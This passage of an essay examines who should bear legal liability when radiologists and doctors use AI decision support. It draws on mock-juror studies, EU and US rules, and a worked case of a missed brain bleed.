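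*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* found that participants held the supervisor of a supervised AI more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one, and blamed others connected with the AI less when it was supervised. Adding a supervisor may move blame away from the company that built the system, even if the supervisor can do little. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, people also blamed drivers for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably have avoided.

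Experiments with mock jurors have tested this in medicine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged whether a radiologist was liable for missing either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest. In one version there was no AI. In the others, an AI had either found the problem or missed it too, and some participants were told the AI's error rates.

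Study participants were more likely to hold the radiologist liable when the AI had found what the radiologist missed. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, said this could leave radiologists worse off than if they had missed the abnormality without AI. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, participants judged the radiologist less harshly when they knew the AI's error rates.

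Those rates matter because a court sees only the case in which the AI was right. Suppose nine in ten of an AI's warnings are false. A radiologist who dismisses a warning after looking carefully will usually be correct, but the patients she was right about don't sue. A jury needs such figures to judge fairly whether dismissing a warning was reasonable, even though they did little to help people find cancers.

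A follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gave 282 people a hypothetical case of a missed brain bleed. Nearly 75% found that a radiologist who read the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for a radiologist who read it twice. The mistake and the injury were the same in both versions. If the two groups were about equal in size, the true difference plausibly lies between 11 and 33 percentage points. A second reading is some evidence of care, but a hospital could also add one as a legal precaution without finding any more bleeds.

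Treatment decisions raise the same problem. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios in which an AI recommended standard or unusual care, a doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues summarise the American evidence as showing that jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting AI advice. Their own trial addresses countries where court-appointed experts, rather than jurors, determine liability.

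The percentages may not carry over to trials, because mock jurors read a short description, while real jurors hear witnesses and deliberate together. But doctors who expect such verdicts have a reason to agree with the machine. Article 14 will require that doctors be free to overrule it, but that freedom is less useful if overruling the machine makes them easier to sue.

### Who should pay?

In a survey of European radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm from an AI system, and another 41% favoured sharing that responsibility with the manufacturer.

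Traditional malpractice law puts liability mainly on the clinician, as *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* notes. There are good reasons for that. The radiologist is often the last person who can stop the mistake. The threat of a lawsuit may make her more careful, and some doctors would probably stop checking the machine if they could always blame it. The patient also knows whom to sue without having to investigate how the software works.

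The case against holding the radiologist solely liable is that she doesn't choose the software, set its threshold or decide how many scans she must read. She may also be unable to pay for a patient's lifetime of care. And if she bears the whole cost, the people who could make the system safer have less reason to do so.

Suppose a hospital could pay $60,000 a year for a second radiologist to read every scan with an AI warning, and this would prevent one serious injury every five years. Each injury costs $1 million in compensation, so the precaution saves an average of $200,000 a year. A hospital that bears the full cost of injuries should therefore buy it. But if the radiologist pays all the compensation, the hospital saves nothing by preventing the injury. If the hospital pays a quarter, it saves $50,000 a year, which is less than the precaution costs.

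Dividing damages by fixed percentages can therefore leave everyone with too little reason to take precautions. A court can avoid this by holding the hospital liable for the full amount whenever it omitted a precaution that was worth its cost. Many legal systems also let a victim recover full damages from any one of several wrongdoers, who then divide the cost among themselves. This rule resembles Kiener's view that people who jointly cause a harm must each answer for all of it.

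Employers are often already liable for their staff's negligence. This rule suits decision support well, because the employer controls the working conditions, can usually pay damages, and can negotiate with the supplier. It works less well where the radiologist is an independent contractor.

Suppliers can be liable for a defective product even if they weren't careless, and the EU's 2024 directive on product liability expressly treats software as a product. But if a supplier states that its tool misses 5% of bleeds, a single missed bleed doesn't by itself make the tool defective. If the radiologist and the hospital also took reasonable care, the patient may be unable to win a claim against anyone. Sweden and New Zealand partly address this by compensating many medical treatment injuries without proof of fault.

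### A missed brain bleed

AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case from the follow-up experiment. Doctors suspected a stroke and needed a scan to rule out bleeding before giving t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug. The AI marked a bleed, but the radiologist missed it. The drug worsened the bleeding, and the patient suffered irreversible injury.

Suppose the log also records that the radiologist was alone at 3 a.m. with 20 scans waiting. She looked at this one for 50 seconds and dismissed the mark as a harmless calcium deposit. The supplier had said that half of the software's warnings would be correct, but at this hospital only one in ten had been.

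*Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* explains that a radiologist is liable only if she caused harm through some fault. The hospital could test for fault by mixing the scan with ordinary ones and having other radiologists read them with the same marks and at the same pace. If eight out of ten recognised the bleed, she probably fell below the professional standard. If only three did, it would be unfair to call her negligent just because the machine happened to be right. A jury that knew only about the correct warning might well find her negligent anyway.

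The test would not clear the hospital, because its radiologists may all be working too fast. The hospital could have required a second opinion whenever the AI marked a bleed and a doctor wanted to give t-PA. It had records showing that nine in ten warnings were false, and should have investigated why. If it changed the software's threshold without checking the effect, it bears much of the fault. If the supplier knew that the software worked badly with this hospital's scanner and didn't tell the hospital, the hospital should be able to recover money from the supplier.

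Regulation would decide little of this. In the United States, the software would still count as a device because it analyses images, even if it passed the FDA's test of independent review. In the EU, the AI Act's oversight duties will not apply to such a product before August 2028, and may never apply if the supplier sells it before then and does not change the design.

The fairest arrangement is probably for the patient to claim the full amount from the hospital, which can then pursue the supplier if the product was defective. The radiologist would contribute only for serious misconduct, such as signing the report without opening the scan. She would still have to tell the patient's family what she saw and why she dismissed the mark, and the hospital would have to explain why 20 scans were waiting.
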